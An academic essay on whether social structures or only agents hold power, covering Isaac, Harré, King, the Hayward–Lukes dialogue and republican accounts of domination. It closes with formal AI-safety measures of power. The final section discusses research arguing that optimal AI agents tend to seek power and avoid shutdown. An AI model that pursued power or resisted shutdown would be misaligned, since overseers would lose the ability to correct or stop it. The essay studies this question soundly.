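Realists can also attribute power to people and use structures to explain why they have it, as the American political theorist Jeffrey Isaac did in *Power and Marxist Theory* (1987). Wilson and Nesbit (2005), in *The Problem of Power*, quote his definition of power as "an enduring capacity to act, which may or may not be exercised" on a given occasion. Copper, for example, can conduct electricity because of its atomic structure, even when no current is flowing through it. In Isaac's account, a teacher can set essays, direct discussion and award grades because of the relation between teachers and students, and keeps this power during the summer holiday.

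Isaac was arguing against Dahl's formula, which focuses on the moments when A makes B change course. Isaac thought that power mostly looks like a teacher setting an essay and the students writing it, with everyone doing what teachers and students normally do. Dahl could rightly answer that the students would not have written *this* essay if the teacher had not set it. But his formula would then describe each success without explaining why the next teacher will succeed too.

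The teacher–student relation is internal in Bhaskar's sense, since neither position exists without the other. It is also unequal, though students have some powers, such as the ability to disrupt a lesson. The relation also depends on people outside the classroom. A grade matters because employers and universities will act on it. If they stopped reading transcripts, the teacher would lose much of her power over the class, even if nothing changed between her and her students. The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg calls such outsiders "peripheral agents", a term Abizadeh adopts in his account of social structure.

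In Isaac's theory, the teacher is the holder of power, the student is the subject and the relation between them is the source. Abizadeh would call the teacher's power positional. An agent-centred theorist can accept all of this, and Dowding, who lists authority among the resources that give people power, probably can too. Isaac's realism gives structures a large part in explaining power while still attributing that power to people.

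### Harré and Varela: only persons act

The most awkward objection to Bhaskar came from Rom Harré, who had taught him at Oxford and, with Edward Madden, had developed the account of causal powers on which critical realism relies. On that account, causal powers belong to *powerful particulars*, individual things that can act because of what they are, as acid can dissolve zinc. Harré and Charles Varela argued in 1996 that people are the only powerful particulars in social life, so social structures have no causal powers of their own.

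In *The Siren Song of Substantivalism*, Harré argues that only persons have causal powers. Powers show themselves in dispositions, and a disposition must belong to something that stays the same thing over time, a condition only persons meet. In his view, "social structure" is a convenient metaphor for clusters of practices, chiefly ways of talking and making sense of things together, not the name of an entity.

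Bhaskar's concessions make him vulnerable to this objection. He didn't want to treat society as a thing that stands above people, so he said that a structure exists only in the activities it governs and is "present only in its effects". But a particular that exists only in its effects is a poor candidate for producing them. He could give structures a more independent existence, but then he would repeat the error he found in Durkheim. Otherwise, Harré and Varela can ask what has the power.

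Elder-Vass has an answer for organisations. A bank has parts, can own land and owe money, and remains the same bank when its staff and premises change. Persons are therefore not the only things that meet Harré's condition of staying the same thing over time, unless we decide in advance that organisations don't count. This answer does not extend to the law of debt or the labour market, which do not act even in the sense that a bank does.

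Mouzelis, in *Social Causation*, takes a position between Harré's side and the critical realists. He argues that structures as well as actors have causal powers, which Harré's side denies, because actors could bring about nothing without structures. But he also argues, against the critical realists, that structures' powers differ in kind from actors' powers. The difference can be explained with a distinction by the philosopher Fred Dretske, which Abizadeh cites. A *triggering cause* is the event that sets a process going, and a *structuring cause* is a background condition that lets one event cause another. When pressing a button rings a bell, the press is the triggering cause and the wiring is the structuring cause. In the eviction, the triggering cause is a missed payment, and the structuring cause is the law of debt, under which a man can lose his farm for missing a payment.

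Harré and Varela are right if they mean that structures never start anything, and Bhaskar agreed with them when he said that everything in society happens through people's actions. But if they mean that structures make no difference to what happens, the example of the missed payment counts against them. The same man could miss the same payment and keep his land in a county with a law that protected farms from creditors.

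### King: structure is other people

The British sociologist Anthony King accepted that people face conditions they did not choose, but held that these conditions consist only of other people, past and present. In "Against Structure" (1999), he argued that Archer arrives at an independent structure by looking at society from the position of one individual. To that individual, prices and laws seem fixed. When we look at everyone together, however, prices are what grocers charge, and the law is what judges and sheriffs do.

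King was not an individualist, and Social Theory Applied's *Where do you go beyond structure and agency* (2013) quotes his later view that agency "is not the property of the individual" but arises in relations between people. He thought theorists of structure and agency had invented a "distant autonomous being" because they found mere human relations inadequate. He wanted instead a sociology that studies how people understand and define one another. *Relational Thinking* contains a similar complaint about sociologists who rejected determinism and added some agency to their theories, but went on treating structures as "social things" outside the actors.

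King has found a gap in Bhaskar's argument. That a structure existed before each individual does not imply that it is separate from all individuals. French, for example, existed before any speaker now alive, but it does not follow that it could exist without any speakers, and Bhaskar never thought it could.

Archer replied that many of the people in question are dead. Their actions left conditions that still constrain us, and these conditions can persist without anyone acting to maintain them. King's phrase "past and present" seems to allow for this, but the parents who had small families forty years ago are not doing anything to today's pensioners. The pensioners face the shortage that resulted, and "other people" describes only where it came from.

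This answer works very well for some things the dead have left behind, such as an age structure, a worn-out field or a city built for cars, because these persist without anyone's help. It works much less well for laws and norms. Dead legislators wrote the law of debt, but if every judge, clerk and sheriff in the county forgot about it tonight, no one would be evicted under it tomorrow. Here King seems right that the constraint consists in what living people do and expect one another to do. Archer can still say that no one of them can end it alone, and that ending it together would take time. But then the constraint's independence is a matter of degree, and it comes from the difficulty of coordinating rather than from the past.

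Critical realism is awkward to use in a theory of power because the inherited conditions most clearly independent of living people, such as the age structure, are the ones we are least inclined to call power over anybody. Laws of property and norms of gender are much more plausible cases of power, but they depend on living people constantly upholding them.

### What a mountain pass lacks

A mountain pass has causal powers too. Suppose a village sells its cheese in the valley, and the only road there runs through a pass that snow closes from November to April. The pass greatly affects what the villagers can do, so by Bhaskar's test it is as real as the law of debt. In winter the villagers lose the power *to* sell their cheese, but nobody would say that the mountain dominates them. Causal power is therefore not enough for social power, and proving that structures are real does not show that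 they have power over people.

Critical realists need not dispute this, since Bhaskar denied that structures have purposes. They attribute to structures only what Abizadeh calls entity power.

*Free will, determinism and the "problem" of structure and agency* quotes the political scientist Colin Hay, who holds that social structures relate to agents in a qualitatively different way from physical ones. The paper replies that this difference has no bearing on whether a structure has causal effects on what people can do, since a closed road limits travel whether its cause is social or physical. The difference does matter to whether we should speak of domination, and changing the story of the pass a little at a time shows where it begins to matter.

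If the snow melts but custom still keeps everybody off the road in winter, people's own conduct keeps it closed, and different conduct would open it. Steinbeck's tenant had this contrast between natural and human constraints in mind when he compared his eviction with lightning and earthquakes. The ageing population does not meet the condition that different conduct would remove the constraint, at least for the next twenty years, because nothing people could now do differently would supply the missing adults. But a constraint is not domination just because people's conduct maintains it. The custom closes the road to everybody and subordinates no one to anyone else. Similarly, only people's conduct maintains English grammar, which limits what English speakers can do but does not dominate them.

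Now suppose the custom allows valley families through but not villagers. The villagers must then sell their cheese to a valley family at whatever price it offers. People in one position now depend on people in another, as students depend on teachers in Isaac's example, and the villagers cannot leave the relation without giving up their living. This looks like domination. The custom is the source of the power, but the valley families hold it, because any of them can cut the price on a whim.

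So we can reasonably call a structure's effect domination only if it has at least two further features. People's conduct must sustain the constraint, so that they could lift it by acting differently, even if they would have to act together. The constraint must also make some people dependent on others for something they cannot easily do without. Roberts's reading of Marx would relax the requirement of dependence on *others*, since he thinks market forces can dominate every producer at once.

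Now suppose the valley families compete so hard for customers that any family that paid a villager more, or charged its own buyers more, would be out of business by spring. The villagers are as dependent and as poor as before, but no family has any real choice about the price. Pettit and Lovett would look for someone whose will the villagers depend on, and would have trouble finding one. The custom has the same causal powers as it had when the families could set the price on a whim, so we cannot tell from a theory of causal powers whether the villagers are still dominated.

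## Hayward and Lukes on domination without a dominator

Steven Lukes holds that agents have power only if they are able either to act or not to act. The valley families have no such choice, because they compete so hard that each must pay the going price or close. On Lukes's view, each family merely passes the market price on to the villagers and has no power over what they earn. Clarissa Hayward would say that the villagers are still subject to power, because people keep the custom going, it harms some and spares others, and people could change it. Hayward and Lukes argued for these positions in alternating parts of their 2008 dialogue, mostly through a real case, the housing of poor and black people in older American cities.

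Hayward and Lukes both reject the idea that structures determine what people do and the idea that people exercise power only when they consciously mean to. They also agree that people are subject to power when social arrangements severely and avoidably limit their options. They disagree about whether those people must be subject to someone's power.

### Lukes: powerful because responsible

According to Lukes, the powerful are those whom we can hold responsible for significant outcomes. He includes outcomes they do not intend and outcomes of their inaction, as he does in his criticism of Dowding. A town official who stands by while a firm harms her poorer constituents exercises power over them, even if she is merely inept. Lukes wants the concept to be this broad because we often blame people for results they neither intended nor actively brought about.

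In his account, structures limit what powerful agents can do, and they may contribute to domination, but they do not hold power themselves.

In reply to Hayward, Lukes distinguished several kinds of responsibility. We hold people morally responsible when we praise or blame them, and historically responsible when we trace a major event to them, as some trace the rise of Nazism to the treaty makers at Versailles. Both normally require that the person helped to cause the outcome, but legal and political responsibility need not. For example, a minister may have to answer for a housing shortage that began before she took office. Lukes concluded that officials who could help to remedy an injustice are "responsible and thus powerful", even if they did nothing to cause it.

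That "thus" is doubtful, because people can be responsible for things they cannot change. A company director, for example, may be legally liable for debts she cannot pay. Lukes's other condition, that the agent could have made a difference, seems to be what identifies the powerful. If so, responsibility often follows from power and is a reason for wanting to find out who has it, but it does not show who does.

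### Four ways to lose a house

Housing markets in older American cities favour the rich and the white. Several processes produce this pattern, and Hayward and Lukes disagree about only some of them.

A landlord who turns away black applicants is the easy case, because she could accept them and her decision denies them the flat. Hayward and Lukes agree that she has power over them and that we may blame her.

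A suburban official who bans blocks of flats is also powerful on Lukes's view, because she could decide otherwise. Hayward does not object to holding her responsible, but asks why so many officials make the same decision. The official answers to the suburb's voters, and people who could live there only by renting a flat have no vote because they do not live there yet. She must also compete with neighbouring towns for businesses and wealthy residents. If she allowed the flats and lost her seat, her successor would face the same voters and the same competition. Lukes replies that this shows only that structures limit her power. That is a fair answer about her, but Hayward's question is more useful to someone who wants to change zoning across the country.

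The moves to the suburbs are harder to describe as an exercise of anyone's power. During the twentieth century, industry automated and left the older cities, and many middle-class white families left too. The cities lost tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans arrived from the rural South and needed affordable housing. The departures did serious harm together, though no single one made a noticeable difference. Suppose a city has 100,000 households, each paying $1,000 a year towards services that cost $100 million. If one household leaves, the others must each pay about a cent more. If 20,000 leave, the remaining households must each pay $1,250 or lose a fifth of their services.

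Lukes says that we must explain this part of the pattern structurally, to the extent that nobody coordinated it. Hayward accepts that few people would blame a family for moving, but denies that technology and markets alone caused the moves. American municipalities can decide how their land is used and spend their taxes on services for residents only. These rules give a family that can afford to move a reason to want what harms the people it leaves behind. Legal theorists have proposed limiting this local control, and they can argue for this without showing that any household is to blame.

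Federal mortgage policy shows how the actions of identifiable people can become structure. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a New Deal agency, guaranteed home loans. This lowered down payments and interest rates and gave borrowers longer to repay, so many white working-class and middle-class families could buy a home for the first time. The agency rated a property favourably only if the surrounding neighbourhood was racially segregated, and it recommended covenants to keep neighbourhoods segregated. Hayward reports that from the start of the programme to the early 1960s the FHA insured mortgages on close to a third of new American housing. African Americans, who were about a tenth of the population, received less than 2 per cent of those mortgages, and the ones they received were disproportionately in segregated neighbourhoods in the South.

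Anyone asking who had power over a black applicant in 1940 could name the officials who wrote and applied the FHA's rules. By 2008, Hayward says, no American government agency discriminated in mortgage lending or insurance. But white families had accumulated wealth in their houses and acquired an interest in protecting property values. That interest, together with local control of land and taxes, continued to produce racial inequality, even where homeowners had never heard of the FHA's rules.

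On Lukes's view, the pattern was an effect of power while the officials were making their decisions, but much of it is now structural. Hayward finds this unsatisfactory because a black family looking for a house may have faced much the same obstacles in 2008 as in 1940. Lukes can still hold the officials historically responsible for today's pattern. He can also point out that in 1940 the agency could have removed an obstacle by changing its rule, whereas by 2008 no single office could do so.

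American courts have faced a similar choice. As Hayward describes it, the Supreme Court under Earl Warren ordered remedies when plaintiffs showed a pattern of discriminatory effects. Under his successors, plaintiffs had to show that a public agent intended to discriminate. She favours returning to the earlier standard. The later standard is much narrower than Lukes's concept of power, which does not require intention.

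### Social, unequal and remediable

Hayward proposes that we treat a significant constraint on freedom as a matter of power if it has social origins, affects people unequally and can be remedied. Of the obstacles at the mountain pass, the custom that stops only the villagers is the one that meets all these conditions, and it does so whether or not the valley families can set their own prices.

The test also picks out arrangements that most of us would want to keep. A rule that only qualified surgeons may operate, for example, is social and unequal, and a legislature could abolish it. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, had already suggested that power relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to help shape them. A licensing rule that patients and would-be surgeons can contest through a fair political process does well by this standard, while suburban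 zoning does badly because the people it keeps out have no say in it.

Hayward's test requires that a constraint be remediable, which means that some set of people could lift it together. Lukes counts agents as powerful if they could make a difference "separately or together". Whether that should include these people depends on how easily they could act together. A city council has meetings and votes, whereas the households that might move to the suburbs are an aggregate with no procedure for deciding to stay. If Lukes counts the households as powerful, he must give up the idea that uncoordinated outcomes are structural. If he does not, then some remediable constraints have no powerful agent behind them, as Hayward says.

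Hayward is not entirely consistent about this either. Abizadeh lists her among those who attribute power to structures themselves. In the dialogue, however, she also attributes power to the people who share responsibility for a pattern, writing of the institutions "through which, together, they exercise power".

Lukes exploits this point by observing that Hayward wants people to gain the collective capacity to reshape their constraints, which is itself a kind of agency. Reformers can study and contest a zoning system without calling it powerful. Lukes also cites Václav Havel's argument that people under communist rule could weaken a regime by refusing to repeat its slogans. Theorists of impersonal domination also use Havel, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they stress his grocer, who helps maintain the system he lives under by putting a slogan in his shop window. The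 grocer illustrates both points, because the regime depends on people like him but loses very little if he alone takes the sign down.

### Hurricane Katrina and the fear of excuses

Lukes worries mainly that powerful people will hide behind structural explanations. He illustrates this with Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first to respond. His assistant secretary Paul McHale said that the Pentagon could physically have sent combat troops without the governor's consent, but asked whether anyone would have wanted that on their conscience. Meanwhile, Sheriff Warren Evans of Michigan sent food, water and a rescue team, even though his governor had pleaded with him to wait for formal requests.

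Evans's conduct suggests that officials had chosen to respect some of the limits they cited. The comparison is imperfect, since a sheriff who sends supplies does not raise the same constitutional problem as a government that sends soldiers into a state uninvited. But Lukes argues that observers can only decide where structure ends and choice begins by judging what an official could reasonably have done. The official has an obvious interest in that judgment.

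Two years after the flood, a housing shortage had nearly doubled rents in New Orleans. The federal emergency agency was closing its trailer camps, and a spokesman said that individuals were responsible for finding suitable housing. The city housing authority had approved the demolition of 4,000 damaged public housing units to make way for developments that many former residents could not afford. Martha Kegel, who ran a group of charities for the homeless, replied that badly designed federal levees had caused most of the loss of affordable housing, so the federal government was shirking its responsibility by withdrawing help. Lukes regards Kegel's reply as a model analysis because it names an agent that could do something. He contrasts it with the talk of "system failure" that followed the storm, which makes everyone and no one responsible.

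Hayward grants that talk of structures can serve as an excuse, but answers that looking only for culprits can too. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended dividing cities into many small municipalities, arguing that people could choose the mix of taxes and services they preferred by moving. Hayward objects that families who cannot afford a district with good schools do not *prefer* bad ones. She imagines a follower of Tiebout who says that the resulting inequality is nobody's fault, since no one intended it, and concludes that nobody need do anything about it. She thinks this conclusion is too easy to reach if we reserve the language of power for blameworthy agents.

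Both warnings are predictions about how people will use words, and neither Hayward nor Lukes offers evidence about which excuse is more common. The warnings are also compatible, since one can both blame the landlord and reform the zoning system. Hayward recommends much the same: theorists should study patterns of constraint and, as citizens, hold individual wrongdoers to account.

### Responsibility without fault

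To explain what people owe when they are not at fault, Hayward draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young distinguished liability, which we assign by tracing harm to someone's wrongful act, from a political responsibility shared by everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust outcome. People can share this responsibility without anyone working out how much each contributed. The family that moved to the suburbs owes nobody damages, but it should try to understand the arrangement it takes part in and work with others to change it.

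*Who Should Fight Domination?* applies a similar idea more widely. Dominators, the people they dominate, and the peripheral agents who uphold the relationship share political responsibility. All of them should try to undermine the positions they occupy instead of simply using them. Bystanders who play no part in reproducing the domination have only a limited duty to help. Giving responsibilities to the victims is not an accusation, though it may seem harsh. Renters, for example, act on this responsibility when they organise against a zoning rule.

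Young's account does not fit easily with Lukes's formula. A family can share responsibility for segregation because it contributes to it, even though it can do almost nothing to change it alone. If so, we cannot infer from people's responsibility that they are powerful, even in politics. This helps Hayward show that impersonal constraints create duties, but it also means that these constraints can create duties whether or not we call them power.

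### Bates's criticism of both

The political scientist Stephen Bates thought that Hayward and Lukes had both misunderstood structure. In *Re-structuring Power* (2010), he argued that neither fully showed how power exists in structures as well as in agents, and he proposed a realist alternative that would. Vogler (2013), in *Eine kritische Auseinandersetzung mit Stephen Bates Weiterentwicklung von Steven Lukes*, sets out his objections in detail.

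Bates objects that Lukes leaves us unable to explain what structures contributed once we have found a responsible agent. Vogler gives the example of a government that must cut its spending because the population is ageing. It can choose which services to cut, or borrow instead, so Lukes would call it powerful and responsible, although demographic change created the problem. Lukes has a reasonable reply, because he says that explanations in terms of power hold only *to the extent* that agents could make a difference. He can therefore attribute the choice of cuts to the government and the need for savings to the ageing population.

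Bates's objection to Hayward is more damaging. In an earlier book, Hayward defined power as a network of boundaries on what people can do. Bates points out that replacing "power" with "structure" in sentences that use this definition does not change their meaning, which supports Dowding's charge that talk of structural power is redundant. Bates also thinks Hayward makes structures too much a matter of shared meanings and expectations. Like other critical realists, he defines them as systems of relations among social positions.

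Bates bases his definition of power on Rom Harré's. Something has the power to do A if, in suitable conditions, it will do A because of its own nature. For human beings, "can" replaces "will", which leaves them free to refrain. Bates applies the definition to structures as well as people, although Harré himself came to deny that structures have causal powers. We cannot use this definition, or other accounts of causal power, to determine when a structure dominates anyone.

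### Does domination need a dominating agent?

Republican philosophers have asked the same question using a more exact definition of domination. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines it as exposure to another agent, individual or collective, who can interfere in your choices more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire you for speaking out about the government dominates you even while letting you say what you like, because you speak only with the employer's permission.

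Dominators must also know that they have this power, since people cannot use a power they are unaware of. The households that leave a city therefore do not dominate the people who stay. Most of these households do not know what their departure will do, and none could use it to interfere with anyone at will.

The nineteenth-century labour republicans raise a problem for this view. A worker without land or tools has to find an employer. She may not have found one yet, so no particular employer's will can explain why she is not free to go without. Pettit has answered that structures such as workplace law *facilitate* domination. On that account, the worker is at risk of domination until somebody hires her, and is dominated from then on.

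In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) argues that this understates what structures do. She starts with a mugger who points a gun at you in a park. Pettit holds that the mugger dominates you. But if the ability to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger also seems to dominate everybody else he could shoot, including a sunbather who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is threatening, domination is no longer distinct from interference.

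Gädeke's solution is to look at the society around the park. If the police and courts would punish the mugger no matter whom he robbed, he is dangerous but dominates nobody. If people tolerate the mugging of women, he dominates the women he has noticed, because his power over them doesn't depend on luck or on nobody passing by. She calls this *interpersonal domination*. Women he has not noticed, and women who avoid men altogether, still live under norms that deny them an equal voice in interpreting what happens to them. She calls this *systemic domination*, and it requires no particular dominator.

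Gädeke nevertheless denies that "the system as such" has power beyond that of the agents in it. Systemic domination comes from the daily conduct of countless peripheral agents, none of whom need be in a position to dominate a given woman. Her account also explains why English grammar does not dominate its speakers, since any of them can take part in changing it.

Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, goes further, arguing that institutions themselves dominate. On his view, the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker, and we misdescribe these cases if we look only at the master or the boss. One master's kindness would leave the law of slavery intact, but the master, unlike the law, can decide whether to beat someone. A theory that makes the institution the dominator therefore needs another way to describe the master's power.

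Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, tries to accommodate both by distinguishing the dominator, the dominated and the *regulator*. Suppose a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. He dominates her, but not structurally. Now suppose someone pushes only women into pits. That person is a regulator, and the man's power over the woman has become structural. In real societies, laws and norms can serve as regulators. Vrousalis thinks that those who say structures dominate have confused the ground of domination with the one who dominates. A cathedral's roof may enable its walls to support one another, but that does not give the roof the walls' power.

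Vrousalis also argues that people can hold power collectively without acting as a group. He imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards. A few prisoners manage to become guards, and guards remain about 1 per cent of the population, though nobody planned it. All 1,000 people could live without the prison, but the guards would be worse off. Each guard therefore keeps order out of self-interest, and none needs to intend that they do it together. Vrousalis thinks capitalists have power over workers in the same way.

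The example of the guards fits homeowners who vote against flats better than families who leave the city. Each guard enforces discipline on prisoners, and each of those homeowners helps to keep people out, but a departing family enforces nothing. Vrousalis would also disagree with Lukes about the valley families. He holds that structural constraints on dominators do not stop them from dominating, so competition over prices would not by itself show that the families have no power over the villagers.

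### Facts, words and purposes

Hayward and Lukes disagree very little about the facts. Both accept that discriminating landlords, zoning decisions and uncoordinated moves contributed to the housing pattern. What officials could have done is a harder question in the case of Katrina, but Hayward does not defend them.

Much of the disagreement between Hayward and Lukes is about words. Guzzini (1993), writing about international relations, proposed keeping "power" for agents, using "governance" for effects that no particular agent produces, and calling the study of both "power analysis". Hayward and Lukes could describe an American city in this vocabulary without contradicting each other. Abizadeh's distinction between the power of structures and the power of agents would also let them do this.

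They would still care about the choice of words because their purposes differ. Lukes wants every accusation of power to have somebody who must answer it. Hayward wants people who study power to examine unjust patterns even when nobody can answer for them, and fears that a milder word would make those patterns seem less urgent.

The republican debate adds the moral question of whether people without a master can suffer the same wrong as people with one, which no choice of terms will settle. On Pettit's view they cannot, because the wrong lies in living by another's permission. Gädeke thinks it lies in having no equal say over the norms that govern one's life, so people without a master can suffer it too. Would-be renters with no vote in the suburb that keeps them out fit her description closely. City residents whose taxes rise because others have left fit it less well, since they have the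 same vote as before, although it now controls less money.

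## Where individuals enter the formal measures of power used in AI safety

Lazar, writing about the power that people exercise through AI systems, sides with Lukes in this dispute and holds that "all power is ultimately exercised by agents". He grants that structures can affect people in ways we would call power if we could trace them to somebody's decision. But he thinks other concepts describe these effects well enough, whereas no other concept describes one agent's power over another. He adds that he cannot settle the question.

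Like Guzzini's proposal, this argument is about how to divide up a vocabulary, and it works only if somebody keeps track of the effects of structures under another name. Lazar also sets aside "power to", and suggests that the theory of distributive justice should cover it. That theory is about how a society should share out benefits and burdens. He keeps "power over", which he measures by how much A can do to B, how much of B's life it covers, and how many people A can do it to. Small effects can add up, so someone who could shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent might decide the result in an evenly divided electorate.

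Lazar's premise is agent-centred but not individualist, since he thinks companies and some AI systems can hold power. If a program only applies rules that its owners wrote, the owners have the power. If it has learned its own rules and works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control effectively, the system itself may be exercising power, whether or not it is conscious. Lazar regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases.

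### States, actions and goals

Researchers in AI safety want measures of power that a computer can calculate, and most of their measures are of "power to". Nearly all of these measures use the same kind of model. A *state* is a description of the whole situation at one moment. In each state an agent chooses one of the available *actions*, and *transition probabilities* give the chance that the action leads to each possible next state. A *goal* may be a set of states that the agent wants to reach, or a *reward function*, which gives each state a number for how good it is. Modellers call this model a Markov decision process if there is one agent, and a Markov game if several agents act at once.

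Suppose that Steinbeck's tenant can keep farming, pick cotton for wages, move to town or drive to California, and that each choice leads with certainty to a different outcome. The model then has one agent, four actions and four outcomes.

Now suppose the tenant can also ask the bank for another season, and the bank agrees three times in ten. A modeller can make the bank a second agent that chooses whether to agree, or keep the tenant as the only agent and write down that asking leads to another season with probability 0.3. The tenant's prospects are the same either way, but in the second model the bank is part of his environment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) treats an AI assistant as part of the environment too. To calculate a person's influence, it averages over what the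 assistant might do and treats the result as the world's response to the person.

Debt law and the going wage do not choose actions, so a modeller would normally include them only as part of the person's environment.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, which they described in their title as "agent-centric". They treated the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, that runs from an agent's actions to what its sensors later pick up. Empowerment is the most information that the agent could send down this line:

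E(s) = max over p(a) of MI(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the later state, or what the agent can sense of it. MI is mutual information, the average number of bits that seeing S′ reveals about A. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) that the agent could use to choose its actions.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits, and one that can perfectly control which of N distinguishable states occurs has log₂ N bits. When the results of his actions are certain, the tenant with four choices has 2 bits. If the bank takes the land and trying to farm only leaves him picking cotton, he has three distinguishable outcomes and about 1.58 bits. Unreliable actions lower the figure sharply. A person with two actions that each bring the expected result three times in four,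 and the opposite result otherwise, has 0.19 bits instead of 1.

The introductory paper *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that empowerment measures only an agent's *potential* influence, and that the agent need not behave according to the mixture of actions that gives the maximum. Like the powers that Abizadeh describes, empowerment can go unused, but unlike them it does not depend on what the agent wants. The man who attracts a mugger by pulling out his wallet has a full bit of empowerment if he would be robbed when he pulls it out and left alone when he doesn't. The measure is closest to Giddens's idea of power as the ability to make a difference.

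Anything with actions and sensors can have empowerment, including a thermostat or a firm. Other agents need not be present, but if they are, their behaviour is part of the channel. The definition in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) varies the agent's actions while holding the channel fixed, which is awkward when other people react. If two farmers share a well, what one can do depends on how much water the other draws, so calculating either farmer's empowerment requires an assumption about the other's conduct. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

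A more serious problem is that empowerment counts outcomes nobody cares about. For example, a person who wants either tea or coffee could be given one of two machines. One has a working button for each drink. The other makes no drinks but can display 1,024 patterns of coloured lights. The first gives the person 1 bit of empowerment and the second gives 10, so an assistant that tried to maximise empowerment would provide the lights. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such cases can be as extreme as you like.

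### POWER and its assumed spread of goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, brought goals into the measure. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their objectives, so they defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is an average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

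R is a reward function drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from state s onwards if it acted as well as possible for that R. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

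Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state gets a single draw, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. With k such states, POWER is k/(k + 1), so the tenant has a POWER of 0.80 with four choices and 0.75 with three.

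The stuck agent scores 1/2 although it can do nothing. Barry would have called this luck, since it is what the agent can expect without trying. Only the second agent's extra 1/6 comes from being able to choose. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes the same objection that an agent that receives high reward whatever it does has high POWER but no control.

The figures also depend on the assumed distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the reward attaches to being shut down, the shut-down state has the most POWER. To address this, they took any distribution of rewards, reassigned the rewards among the states in every possible way, and counted how many of the reshuffled versions gave each of two states more POWER than the other. They proved that if the first state's options include a copy of the second's, the first has more POWER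 at least as often as the second. They also showed that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is optimal for most reshuffled reward functions, which in many environments means avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent acts on its own values and not on reshuffled versions of them, so the count is little evidence of what any actual agent will do. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shut-down state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland. If AI agents would in fact enter it, we have an easy way to make them safe, but if they would see that its states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged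 that some of the reshuffled versions may be more likely than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that agents with many different goals would seek power, but concludes that in many situations no suitable notion of power would rank the agent's options.

The problem with Dreamland also arises when we measure people's power. If each job's reward is drawn independently at random, a man who can choose among nine nearly identical jobs picking cotton has a POWER of 0.9, while a man who can choose between a farm and a job in town has only 0.67. A researcher can correct this by giving similar jobs similar rewards, but the researcher then has to judge which jobs are similar.

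POWER is defined for a single agent, so other people appear only as part of how the environment responds. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### From a person's goals to a population's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure for AI systems to aim at. They wanted an AI system to increase human power without having to learn what any particular person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from axioms. It builds up in steps:

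1. **Capability.** C(s, g) is the probability that a person would reach goal g if they pursued it from state s, with a reduction for delay. If the goal already holds, C is 1. If everything has ended without it, C is 0. Otherwise C is γ times the expected capability in the next state.
2. **Individual power.** I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, where the sum is over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, so that reliable choices count for more.
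3. **Population power.** P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s)), where the sum is over people. A larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power.

A long-term total then combines P over time and over uncertain futures. The AI system tends to choose actions that raise this total, but it does not always choose the highest-scoring action, because the measure or the system's model of the world may be wrong.

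If we ignore delay, the tenant with four certain choices has an individual power of 2 bits, the same as his empowerment. The two measures can differ when results are uncertain. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. Both have 1 bit of empowerment, because their choice can be inferred from the outcome. With ζ = 2, the first person also has 1 bit of individual power. The second can reach each of four outcomes with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and their individual power is zero.

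Heitzig and Potham defend ζ = 2 with an argument about "nature". A person who can guarantee any of four outcomes has 2 bits. If each outcome instead comes up a quarter of the time whatever the person does, they suggest that we could describe the person as powerless and nature as all-powerful. They think the score should then be equally far below zero, at −2 bits, which requires ζ = 2. Oddly, a tenant who is certain to be evicted whatever he does then has 0 bits, while one whose future depends on such a lottery has −2 bits, though neither can change anything. "Nature" is also a strange name for everything the person doesn't control, since a modeller may have included the labour market and the bank in it.

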